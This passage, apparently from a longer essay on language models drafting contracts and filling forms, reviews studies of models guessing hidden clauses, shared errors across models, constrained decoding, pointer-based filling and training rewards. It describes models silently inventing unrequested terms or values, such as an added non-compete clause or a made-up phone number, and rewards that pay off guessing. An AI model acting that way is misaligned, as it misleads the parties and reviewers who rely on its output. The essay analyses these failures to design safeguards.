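Some drafting needs wording that no template contains. If Calder Printing agreed to let Ines Duarte work four long days a week, for example, someone would have to write a clause for it. A tool that only copies existing text could not do this, but a language model can write a plausible clause in seconds.

Terms that nobody mentioned are harder to supply, because the model has to guess what the parties would have agreed to. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tests how good such guesses are.

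### Guessing a hidden term

Arbel and Hoffman took real, signed contracts, hid a clause in each (they call this masking) and asked readers what it had provided. They treated the parties' own wording as the right answer. This gets around an objection critics had raised to their earlier work, that no experiment could test a model's reading of a contract because there is no agreed correct reading to compare it with.

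The main experiment used three contracts from American court files. In one, a tea company agreed to buy all its bottles from a single manufacturer. The researchers wrote a dispute in which the tea company forecast a need for 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the tea company refused to take them. Readers saw the whole contract except the clause on inventory, and chose one of four answers on whether the tea company had to pay. The correct answer was that it had to pay, because the hidden clause covered stock held as a result of a forecast. The other two contracts concerned an agency's commission on a cancelled concert and a law firm's fee after its client settled without it.

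Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public averaged 55% correct, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%, but the differences between these groups weren't statistically significant. Six models, each run 20 times, averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Legal experience sometimes made answers less accurate. About the bottles, 37.5% of the lawyers were right, compared with 61.6% of the public. According to Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs*, the lawyers who got it wrong mostly assumed that the tea company had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which they took to be the industry norm.

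The models answered the bottle question correctly in 84 of 120 runs, but none of those 84 runs gave the right answer to a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge. In 81 of them, the model chose the contract price, which appears in the first section. The hidden clause allowed either the current market price or the cost of raw materials plus storage. A clause drafted from the models' answers would have identified who had to pay but misstated the amount.

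The models also relied heavily on what such deals usually contain. Given only the contract's title and the dispute, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 88% when they had the contract and 25% by chance. About two-thirds of their advantage over chance therefore came from general expectations. But the text also mattered. Without it, accuracy on the concert contract fell almost to chance, and rewriting all three contracts to favour the other side cut overall accuracy to 60%.

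### Where the guesses fail

Arbel and Hoffman then hid a clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026 filings with the American securities regulator. The same six models chose the right answer 87% of the time. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this result, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well on the 112 contracts filed after their training data ended.

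Accuracy varied a lot by type of contract or clause:

| Type | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights | 67% |
| Indemnification (one party's promise to cover the other's losses) | 61% |

The types at the top are highly standardised, while the parties tend to negotiate the ones at the bottom. The researchers also had a model classify each hidden clause by whether it followed or reversed the usual market or legal rule. The six models were right 93.6% of the time on clauses that followed the rule and 59.8% of the time on those that reversed it. These percentages imply that 22 of the 119 clauses reversed the rule and that those 22 account for 53 of the models' 90 wrong answers.

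The classification is rough, since experts could disagree about what is usual. The pattern is still a problem for drafting, because parties have most reason to write a term down when the usual rule doesn't suit them, and the models guessed worst in those cases.

Choosing among four answers is also easier than writing a clause. In a separate test on 145 filed agreements, models reconstructed the hidden provision themselves, and GPT 5.6 graded the results. They succeeded 53% of the time with only a description of the dispute, and 61% when they also had the contract. The 61% figure is a better guide to drafting than the 87%, although it depends on a model's grading.

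### Why a second model misses the same errors

Checking a model's answer against a second model's is a possible safeguard, but it can miss shared errors. All six models answered wrongly on the same five of the 119 contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One was a licence that let the holder sublicense to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the error.

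Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to calculate the chance that two models are wrong together. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

> **chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

When ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated and only the first term is left. Arbel and Hoffman's models had an average error rate of 12.6% and an average correlation of 0.54. Two such models would both be wrong on about 7.5% of contracts. So when the first model was wrong, the second would also be wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 12.6% if their errors were unrelated. The two could still choose different wrong answers, and that disagreement would reveal a problem, but in this experiment the models tended to choose the same wrong answer.

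Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

> **effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of models. Kohli's nine models, from seven model families, counted as only about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. By the same formula, Arbel and Hoffman's six models count as about 1.6 independent votes.

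Using a model from another company seems sensible, though the gain may be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors. But Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim.

A panel of models can still be useful. In the 119-contract test, all six models gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87. Disagreement among the models is therefore a good reason to ask the parties what they want. Agreement is reassuring for an ordinary deal, but in both contracts where the shared answer was wrong, the deal reversed a usual rule.

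It also helps to give the second model a different question. Two models might both treat a non-compete clause as a normal part of an employment agreement. If the second has to find support for the clause in the template or the note, that tendency has less effect on its answer.

### From the courtroom to the draft

When parties dispute something their contract doesn't cover, a judge sometimes has to supply the missing term. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the terms the parties did write give the judge evidence about the missing one, because the terms of a deal depend on one another. The price, for example, partly reflects who bears which risks. Scholars have long assumed instead that the rest of the contract offers little guidance, which leaves the judge to rely on standard legal rules, trade custom or policy.

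One proposal would let each side offer a model's prediction as evidence, as long as it discloses the model, version, prompt and settings. The other side could run its own query, and the judge would still decide and give reasons. Under the same proposal, parties could also include a "choice of model" clause in their contract, naming the model whose output should carry weight.

Courts may acceptably supply a missing term largely because everyone knows it is missing and both sides can contest the proposed replacement. A drafting tool can add a term before signature without anyone noticing, so nobody contests it.

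A judge also has to guess because the parties are in dispute, and their accounts of what they originally intended are likely to favour their own case. Before the parties sign, people can ask them what they intend. An email to the manager would settle the question for Calder Printing, so it doesn't need a model that is right about employment agreements 76% of the time.

The experiments also gave the models the subject of the dispute and the fact that a clause was missing. They therefore measured how well a model can predict a clause's contents, but not whether it can identify when a contract needs one. A model might predict a press operator's non-compete clause exactly and still be wrong to add one to Duarte's agreement, because the template has no such clause and omitting it leaves her freer to change jobs.

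Terms that people wrote down may also be easier to guess than terms they never wrote. Hoffman acknowledges that written terms can leak into the rest of a document. Another section of the concert contract included the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission", which revealed much of the answer. A document may contain no such clues about a matter the parties never discussed.

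Parties sometimes leave a gap deliberately, either because they are happy with the law's default rule or because they disagreed and signed without settling the point. Contracts often require "reasonable efforts", for example, because the parties couldn't agree on anything more precise. Arbel and Hoffman accept that in such cases there is no shared intention to recover. If a drafting tool replaced "reasonable efforts" with a fixed number of hours, it could reopen an argument the parties had chosen to avoid. If nobody noticed the change, one side would gain a term it hadn't won in negotiation.

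Silent additions would also weaken the evidence that Arbel and Hoffman want courts to use. Their method works because people negotiated the surrounding terms. If a model added a non-compete clause to Duarte's agreement, a court might later take the clause as a sign that she and Calder Printing had meant to restrict her in other ways. Arbel and Hoffman raise a similar concern about contracts written entirely by AI agents, because the terms may not reflect any person's intentions.

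Before the parties sign, a model's guesses are more useful as a list of questions for them to consider. Arbel and Hoffman expect parties with a choice-of-model clause to use the chosen model to see how it would fill each gap in the draft. The parties could then write the term down, change it or leave the gap. A gap they leave could still mean either that both sides accepted the model's prediction or that one side disliked it but kept quiet to save the deal.

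### How good is newly written language?

A clause that somebody asked for can still be badly drafted. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four lightweight models write 22 types of clause, including confidentiality, indemnity and termination. They built each prompt around one of 34 possible failures, such as legal invalidity or ambiguity, and set it in a contract with a business, a consumer or a government body.

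A panel of three models scored each clause from 1 to 5 on nine aspects, such as legal soundness and the allocation of risk. The overall score was the worst of the nine, so a clause with eight scores of 1 and one of 4 would get a 4 rather than the average of 1.3.

| Overall score | Share of 8,869 clauses |
|---|---|
| 1: ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2: generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3: ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
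| 4: problematic, possibly unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5: highly dangerous | under 0.1% |

About 59% of the clauses scored 3 or more, where higher scores are worse. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 12.8% of its clauses at 4 or 5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst, with 27.9%. Consumer contracts were the riskiest of the three settings, partly because the models shifted too much risk onto the customer.

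Many of the faulty clauses sounded normal but settled nothing. One read, "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law", without identifying which law. Others were too broad, such as "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances", which has no exception even for fraud.

These rates probably overstate the risk of an ordinary request to a leading model. The models were small and the prompts targeted known weaknesses. The study also took the worst of nine scores, so one overly harsh score decides the result. People reviewed only about a tenth of the clauses, and the study wasn't tied to any one country's law. Still, the clauses looked professional often enough that a user without legal training could easily miss the faults.

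Lawyers make drafting mistakes too. In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai published a comparison of 13 AI tools with in-house lawyers who had an average of ten years' experience. LawSites reports that the comparison used 30 real drafting tasks. HumanSignal, whose software the team used, explains in *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* that a draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate and followed the instructions "without silent assumptions". HumanSignal also says that two models judged each draft and legal experts settled the models' disagreements.

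The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools did so 57% of the time. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one draft out of 30. The tools tested are now more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

The results on individual tasks are more informative than the averages. Every AI tool correctly copied a 10% penalty into a clause, while one lawyer wrote 9%. But in a task that combined a template, a term sheet and emails, only the human lawyer extracted the full company details from a screenshot, and all the AI drafts had incomplete or inaccurate details.

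In the high-risk tasks, 83% of drafts from the specialised legal tools and 55% from the general tools included warnings about legal problems, while the lawyers gave none. In one task, the AI tools flagged a penalty clause as possibly unenforceable in New York. A warning like this leaves the decision to the person responsible for the contract.

### When a new term is legitimate

A workable rule is that a new term belongs in a contract if someone requested it, the draft shows that it is new, and a person with authority accepts it.

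The request can cover many terms at once, as when a lawyer asks for a standard first draft of a services agreement. But asking for a clause doesn't mean asking the model to settle every detail. If Calder Printing requests a non-compete clause for Duarte, the model can write one, but it should put "[12 months? Please confirm]" for the length of the ban unless someone has supplied it. The bottle contract shows why, since the models identified who had to pay but not how much.

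If a model thinks of a useful term that nobody requested, it can suggest the term in a comment outside the contract, which the user can then ask for or ignore. This way, the user benefits from the model's knowledge of other contracts without a guess becoming a term by default. Developers should be careful about rewarding a model for good guesses, because this could encourage it to put them straight into the draft.

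New wording should stay marked until someone has dealt with it. Where there is a template, software can find the additions by comparing the draft with it, without relying on the model's labels. Lawyers seem to want help with checking. In a survey for the drafting comparison, 35% said easier checking would do most to increase their use of AI, while 21% chose better accuracy.

The person who accepts the term needs the authority to do so. An assistant who types up Duarte's details may have no authority to restrict her next job or give her extra training days. For a clause on liability or indemnity, the person should also have legal knowledge or advice, because the models in Narayanan and Singh's study often got such clauses wrong. Duarte has to agree as well, so if the term first appears in a later version of the agreement, she should see it marked as a change.

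This is a rule for drafting, not a statement of contract law, so a court might still enforce a signed term that nobody requested. Following the rule also takes time, and if the software asks for separate approval of every new phrase, users will soon start clicking "accept" without reading. It would be better to let them approve signature lines and other routine wording together, and keep individual approval for the serious terms.

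## Can the software stop a model from inventing content?

Software can make it impossible for a model to invent a value for a slot, but the most common method, constrained decoding, doesn't. It controls only the form of an entry, and it can force the model to output an otherwise unlikely guess. In stronger designs, the model chooses words from the source and an ordinary program does the writing. These designs work well for slots, but they can't prevent invention in passages the model has to write itself.

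### How constrained decoding works

A model normally picks each token from its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes some tokens from the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual chain from a schema to the list of permitted tokens:

1. Before the model starts, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are valid. For a date, the rule might be four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits.
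2. It turns the grammar into a state machine, which keeps track of how far the output has got. After "2027-", the machine expects the first digit of the month.
3. For each state, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the rules. This list is the token mask.
4. At each step, the model scores every token as usual. The software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.
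5. The software rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token and updates the state. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the output is complete.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula for steps 4 and 5. Let p(v) be the model's own probability for token v, and let A be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point. The new probability is:

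> **q(v) = p(v) ÷ Z if v is in A, and 0 if it is not**
>
> **Z = the sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A**

Suppose a model has read the note about Ines Duarte, which gives no start date, and reaches the start date field. It puts 98% of its probability on "null" and 2% on "2027", the beginning of a made-up date. If the schema allows both, Z is 1 and nothing changes. If the schema allows only a date, Z is 0.02:

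> q("null") = 0
>
> q("2027") = 0.02 ÷ 0.02 = 1

The model now has to write a date to which it assigned a very low probability, and the finished file looks the same as one with a date from the note. A developer could record Z at each step as a warning sign, because a value of 0.02 means that the model strongly favoured something the schema forbids. A low value wouldn't prove that the date was missing, since the model might only have favoured "1 March" over "2027-03-01".

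The same formula shows when a constraint helps. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a constraint can't lower the chance of a correct answer that it allows, provided that the prompt, expected format and any prior reasoning stay the same. The constraint divides that answer's original chance by the product of the Z values along the way, none of which is greater than 1. If a model gives 70% to the right date, 10% to a wrong date and 20% to tokens that break the format, removing those tokens raises the right date's chance to 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%.

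The proof holds only if the schema allows the correct answer. For Duarte's start date, the correct answer is null, so a schema that allows only dates cuts the chance of a correct entry from 98% to zero. Allowing null restores that chance, although a model may still not output null, as Usman found with open-weight models.

According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), an exact implementation guarantees that any completed output fits the grammar, but not that the model will finish or that the output means the right thing. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a response can fit its schema and still be false.

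The schema can also influence the values the model writes. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* points out that field names come before their values, so the model reads them as part of the text it is continuing. If a note gives no start date, the model might therefore return null more often for a field called "start_date_stated_in_note" than for one called "start_date", though Calder Printing would need to test this on its own system.

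### How fast and complete are the engines?

Developers call the programs that do this grammar engines. Checking every token in a large vocabulary at every step would be slow, so engines do much of the checking in advance. One engine, XGrammar, sorts tokens into those a rule always accepts, those it always rejects and those whose validity depends on the context. Only the last group needs a full check while the model is writing. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) lists XGrammar as part of popular model-serving software such as vLLM and SGLang.

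Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *XGrammar-2* that the new version of their engine prepares a complex grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original. In their tests on small models, the constraint slowed the whole process by no more than 6%. They were testing their own engine, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found a modest slowdown. It predicted that a JSON constraint would at least halve the speed, but measured a slowdown by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27.

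Constraints can even speed up generation. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six engines on thousands of real schemas. On one set, the Guidance engine took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, against 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as a field name, an engine can insert it without running the model. Locked text in a template is an extreme case, because all of its wording is fixed in advance.

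In tests by Geng and colleagues, the best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's services supported relatively few, but their output nearly always followed the schemas they accepted.

An engine that openly rejects a schema it can't enforce is safer than one that ignores part of it. The company .txt, which develops a rival engine, reports that XGrammar and many other engines silently ignore a schema's restriction to dates in 2026 and allow any date. On 5,047 schemas, .txt counted no provable errors by its own engine and millions by XGrammar and another engine, llguidance. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but a buyer can easily try the date example. With any engine, it makes sense to check the finished output with a separate program.

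Some software falls back to a looser rule when it can't convert a schema. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) enforced only valid JSON for five such schemas. The paper also found that a grammar made from the particular schema worked much better than the general JSON grammar, so the fallback loses that benefit.

### Does a strict format make the answers worse?

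Since 2024, several research teams have reported that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a strict format. They disagree about whether the loss comes from asking for the format or from the software that enforces it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. They gave six open-weight models problems in maths, science and logic, first with no format, then with a request for one, and then with the format enforced. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcement. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, the request alone was enough to produce one.

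Recent closed models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did about as well with a format as without one, or better. So did GPT-5.4 nano when the prompt only requested a format, but enforcing XML cut its maths accuracy by 59 points. It often wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. Enforcing JSON didn't cause a similar drop, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training covered JSON and didn't carry over to other formats.

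Nguyen and colleagues are more favourable to constraints. Given the same prompt and expected format, their open-weight models performed at least as well with enforcement as without it. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters.

A difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen's team marked a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so enforcement raised scores by fixing the format. Lee's team tried to recover answers from badly formatted output, which left less for enforcement to improve. Both teams agree that the request matters more than the decoder.

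The effect on template filling is probably smaller, because copying a job title takes less reasoning than a maths problem. Where a form does need careful reasoning, the model can answer freely first and put the answer into the format in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, using about twice as many tokens. But the model can still invent content. It could correctly write in the first call that the note gives no start date, then have to supply one in the second because the schema requires it.

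### Taking the writing away from the model

The four designs below reduce what the model itself writes. A system can combine them.

| Design | What the model receives | What it returns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only values found in the source | The source and the names of the slots | Words that the software forces to match the source | A true value goes into the wrong slot |
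| Pointers | The source, with numbered words | A position such as "words 6–7", which a program copies | The position is wrong |
| Named placeholders | The names of the slots and a request for new text | Text containing {employee}, which a program replaces | The placeholder is wrong, or the sentence around it is false |
| Locked text kept outside the model | The slots to fill and any passage to write | Only those values and passages, which a program adds to the template | New wording conflicts with the locked text |

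**Values from the source.** An ordinary schema can't limit a field to words in Duarte's note, because a developer writes the schema before anyone has written the note. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) adds a mathematical reason: the grammars that most engines use can't express the rule "repeat this text exactly" for arbitrary text. The software therefore has to build its list of permitted tokens from each new source.

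In one method, the model copies out the whole source and puts tags around the words it selects. At each step, the software allows only the next piece of the source or a valid tag. The model could put an EMPLOYEE tag around "Ines Duarte", for example, but it couldn't misspell her name. It can abstain by leaving a tag out. In tests with six open-weight models, the copy was exact in all but about 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%). In those failures, the model ran out of tokens or never finished its reasoning.

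The model can still tag the wrong words. On four of the six datasets, the remaining errors came from the model choosing the wrong passages. If the note mentioned that Karl's last day was 31 March, a model could tag "31 March" as Duarte's start date. The date would be valid and appear in the source, so a simple check would miss the error.

Copying out a long source to mark a few words is wasteful, so a model can instead return pointers, which give the words' positions. Štulc and Drchal note that this requires the model to count accurately. Numbering the words beforehand avoids most of the counting. The model can also quote the words and have a program find them, but the quote is ambiguous if the words appear more than once in the source.

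A program should do the copying because models make mistakes on long passages. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages exactly, including clauses from contracts filed with the American securities regulator. The models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative or kept writing past the end of the passage. An add-on that helps decide when to start copying, how far to go and when to stop raised the share of exact copies by about 35%, which would take a model from 40 exact copies in 100 to about 54. The team tested the add-on only on small models, and larger ones may copy better. If the model gives only a pointer to the passage, however, it can't miscopy the text, because the program inserts it.

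Some slots can't be filled with copied words. A program should calculate derived values, such as an annual salary. For a yes-or-no question, the model can choose "yes", "no" or "not stated" and cite the sentence that supports its choice. The program can then show that sentence to a reviewer, but it can't check whether the model interpreted it correctly.

**Placeholders** suit new writing that mentions known facts. In a cover letter, the model might write "{employer} will pay you {monthly_salary} a month", and a program would insert the values from the agreement. The program can reject placeholders that aren't on its list and any digits the model types itself. If Duarte's salary later rises, the program can update the letter and the agreement together. But a model could still write "{employer} guarantees {monthly_salary} for two years". The salary would be correct, but the model would have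 invented the guarantee, and a check for digits would miss it because "two" is spelled out.

**Locked text.** After their model changed fixed wording in an employment template, Lauritsen and Westermann suggested semi-structured drafting for templates whose wording must stay intact. They cite Dallma, Westermann's earlier system for drafting legal letters. Semi-structured drafting can guarantee that certain parts of a document don't change. The simplest way is to keep the template in an ordinary program and ask the model only for the missing pieces.

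A grammar engine can also lock wording. With MLC, for example, developers can combine exact text with fields that follow a schema. The model then generates the whole document but cannot change the locked text.

*Decode-Time Grammars* offers a way to measure how much choice is left. It adds up log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step:

> **free bits = log₂(tokens allowed at step 1) + log₂(tokens allowed at step 2) + …**

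The model's freedom, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs the software allows. Locked text scores 0. A choice among three one-token answers scores about 1.6 bits. Free writing with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens scores about 17 bits per token, or about 340 bits for a 20-token sentence. The score doesn't measure how often the model goes wrong, since a field with a very low score can still force it to guess.

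### CRAFT and the problem of finding the right cell

These designs are easiest when someone has already marked the slots. But many office forms are spreadsheets in which a label such as "Name" is beside, above or below the cell that needs an entry, and nothing in the file links the two. Gu and colleagues built the CRAFT system for forms like these.

An agent first fills in the whole spreadsheet. CRAFT compares the result with an untouched copy of the form, using both the cell data and a picture of the page, and flags suspicious entries. It restores any overwritten labels from the copy. In one example, the agent had written an account number over the words "Account Number". An image model then searches for the blank cells, and the agent refills the suspicious area while CRAFT protects the cells it has marked as reliable.

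The team's benchmark, FormFillBench, has 327 forms. For 200 of them, an instruction supplies all the information, so the main difficulty is putting it in the right place. For the other 127, the system must find the information in about five files. An entry is correct only if both the value and its location are right. The table gives the results with a lightweight Gemini model. For each score, it shows the best of 11 other systems, which may not be the same system each time.

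| | Forms with an instruction | Forms with several files |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries: best other system | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Correct entries: CRAFT | 59.7% | 66.5% |
| Fully correct forms: best other system | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| Fully correct forms: CRAFT | 15.5% | 43.3% |

Even when the instruction contained all the information, CRAFT got only 31 of 200 forms completely right. Such forms are hard partly because labels repeat. A business card order has two fields called "Name", one for "Robert J. Miller" and one for "Robert J. Miller, Ph.D." Swapping them would put two true values in the wrong fields.

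The repairs depended on controlling where the agent could write. Without the step that finds the blank cells, the share of correct entries on the forms with several files fell from 66.5% to 24.9%. Leaving out all the checking and repair gave almost the same result, 25.0%.

The benchmark treats a field as null if the source doesn't support a value, and a form isn't fully correct if the system fills a null field. Leaving a null field blank also seems to count as a correct entry. One system, SheetAgent, filled only 2.5% of the fields that needed a value on the instruction forms but scored 8.9% for correct entries.

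On those forms, 96.5% of the fields that CRAFT filled needed a value, but this figure doesn't measure whether the values were correct. Even a wrong salary in the salary field raises the score.

The forms with several files are closer to office work, but they barely test whether a system leaves a field blank when it should, because nearly every field is meant to have an entry. For these forms, the benchmark reports the share of fields that a system filled, and a made-up value would raise that share. CRAFT filled 90.9% of all fields and got 66.5% of all fields right, so roughly a quarter had a wrong entry. The scores don't separate invented values from real ones that the system misread or put in the wrong field.

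### Duarte's agreement with the safest design

Calder Printing's template already marks its slots, so the company doesn't need to search for them. The safest design for its agreement keeps the locked text outside the model and uses pointers for the values. The program numbers the 24 words of the note, and the model returns the positions of the values. Constrained decoding can limit each answer to numbers from 1 to 24 or null, with an added choice of "yes", "no" or "not stated" for the training days.

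| Slot or condition | The model returns | The program writes |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Words 6–7 | Calder Printing |
| Employee | Words 3–4 | Ines Duarte |
| Job title | Words 13–14 | press operator |
| Monthly salary | Word 16 | 4,200 |
| Start date | Null | [START DATE: not in the note, please supply] |
| Training days | "Yes", words 19–24 | Clause 5 |

The program removes the comma after Duarte's name and the extra dollar sign, checks that each value has the right type, and puts the values into the template. The model can't change the notice period because it never handles it, and it has no way to add a non-compete clause.

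The model also can't invent a start date, even if it returns a position in the note instead of null. If it points to "press operator", the program rejects those words because they aren't a date, and leaves the visible gap. No position would produce a date because the note doesn't contain one.

Other mistakes could still get through. The model could swap the two names, so that the agreement has Ines Duarte employing Calder Printing. If the note mentioned Karl's last day, the model could point to that date. It could also misread a sentence about training days. Showing each value beside the words it came from would let the reviewer spot these errors quickly, because there are only six short items to compare.

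Now suppose the user adds, "She'll work Monday to Thursday, ten hours a day. Please write a clause for that." The template has no slot for working hours, so the model has to write something new. It uses a placeholder for Duarte's name, and the program adds the result to the agreement with a label:

> 6. **[NEW, please check]** Ines Duarte works ten hours a day from Monday to Thursday. The employer may change these days with one week's notice.

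The user asked for the first sentence, but the model invented the second. The invented sentence also conflicts with clause 4, which requires a document signed by both parties for any change. The grammar would accept the sentence, and it contains no placeholder or digits for the program to check. The software can confine the invented text to clause 6 and mark the clause for review, but someone still has to compare it with the request and the rest of the agreement.

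This is manageable when one clause in six is new. It helps much less with the statement for a domestic violence order that Lauritsen and Westermann discuss. A program could protect the names and court details in that statement, but the long account of what happened would still be freely generated.

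## How can a model be trained to stay within the source?

Training can reduce invention in passages that software can't control. It can also make invention more common if developers reward the wrong behaviour.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a correct entry, takes away L points for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. If the model's guess has a probability p of being right, then:

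> **expected score for guessing = p − (1 − p)L**

A guess beats a blank when this is above zero, which means:

> **p > L ÷ (1 + L)**

If wrong guesses carry no penalty (L = 0), any guess that might be right is worth making. With L = 1, the model should guess when it is more than 50% sure. Arbel and Hoffman's models guessed hidden contract terms correctly 87% of the time, so guessing would raise their average score as long as L was below 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or about 6.7.

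Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem. At L = 20, the model needs to be about 95% sure to fill in a field. It would omit a salary that it read in a messy note with 90% confidence. But it would still enter a start date that isn't in the note if it was 97% sure of the date because the company's new employees nearly always start on the first of the month. The penalty applies to both entries in the same way, although only the salary comes from the note.

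The reward therefore has to depend on support in the source as well as on correctness. One simple rule gives the point only if the entry is correct and the source supports it, and takes away L points otherwise. The threshold stays the same, but p becomes the chance that the entry passes both tests. For Ines Duarte's start date, that chance is close to zero, however predictable the date is.

Calder Printing might train a model on its old notes, using the agreements that people eventually signed as the answer key. Where an agreement contains a start date that the note lacks, the key should have null for that field. Otherwise, the model will earn a point for guessing the date.

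### Learning from worked examples

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to reproduce examples of good behaviour. Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (June 2026) does this for small models that operate websites, including online forms.

A larger model, GPT-5.4, produces the examples by attempting tasks in a browser. When it lacks information, it asks for it, and another model plays the user and replies. Three automatic verifiers then check each attempt, and Microsoft keeps only the attempts that pass all three:

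- **Correctness.** On live websites, a model scores the attempt against a list of requirements. On six imitation websites, software compares the site's database before and after, and a model judges whether the intended change happened and nothing else did.
- **Efficiency.** A model rates the attempt from 1 to 5, looking for loops and unnecessary clicks. It needs at least a 4.
- **Critical points.** A model checks whether the agent consulted the user where it should have.

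The third verifier is there because an agent could book a hotel room correctly and efficiently using a phone number it had made up.

To decide where the agent should stop, a model answers three yes-or-no questions about each task. Has the user authorised the irreversible step, such as a purchase? Did they give all the details of the task? Did they supply the personal information it requires? The answers give eight combinations, including these four:

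| Request | Authorised? | Task details? | Personal details? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | No | No | No | Ask for the missing details, then for permission |
| Book a standard room for 20–25 December | No | Yes | No | Fill in the dates, ask for the rest, then for permission |
| Sign me up, with a name and email address, and submit it | Yes | No | Yes | Ask for anything missing, then submit |
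| Send this contact form, with every detail supplied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fill it in and submit without pausing |

The last row stops the agent from learning to ask every time. The finished models have an action, ask_user_question, that hands control back to the user. When filling in Duarte's agreement, a model trained this way would ideally use it to ask for her start date.

The training data from live websites lacks examples of the agent asking about something risky, such as identity details or a final booking. A safety filter discards any attempt that includes such a question, because an answer could lead to a real transaction, so these examples have to come from elsewhere in the data.

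The evaluation provides little evidence about whether the agent invents information. No user is present, so software answers each of the agent's questions with a fixed message telling it to continue without making anything up. On WebTailBench v1.5, Microsoft's own test, the judge gives no credit for asking, although it counts a proper stop at a critical point as a success. The original version penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page even when they could continue only by inventing personal information.

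The medium-sized model completed 32.3% of the tasks on the revised test, compared with 24.1% for its predecessor. That score combines searching, clicking and form filling. Microsoft reports that the new models stop at critical points about as often as the old one, but it gives no figures and reports no results for a version trained without the third verifier. The method is sensible, but these results don't show how much made-up content it prevents.

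Shan and colleagues provide a clearer test of supervised examples. They trained four open-weight models on 7,996 examples of product questions in which some evidence was missing or contradictory. After training, Qwen3-Omni-30B abstained on 83.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 22.6%. Its needless abstentions on questions the evidence did answer fell from 27.2% to 13.4%.

The smallest model, TLive-Omni-4B, also went from abstaining in 47.3% of the cases where it should to 92.2%, but its needless abstentions rose from 23.0% to 29.1%. Examples can therefore teach a model to leave fields blank without teaching it which ones should be blank. The benchmark is an imperfect test of empty fields, because 426 of its 668 unanswerable questions involve contradictory evidence.

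### Teaching a model to copy

Another method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and trains the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used it to train models to copy from the source, after noticing that models whose answers copied more text tended to make fewer unsupported statements.

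They measure copying in two ways. If |A| is the length of the answer and |f| is the length of each copied fragment, then:

> **copy coverage = (sum of |f|) ÷ |A|**
>
> **copy density = (sum of |f|²) ÷ |A|**

A ten-word answer containing six scattered words from the source has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of 0.6. If those six words form one continuous phrase, the coverage is still 0.6, but the density rises to 3.6.

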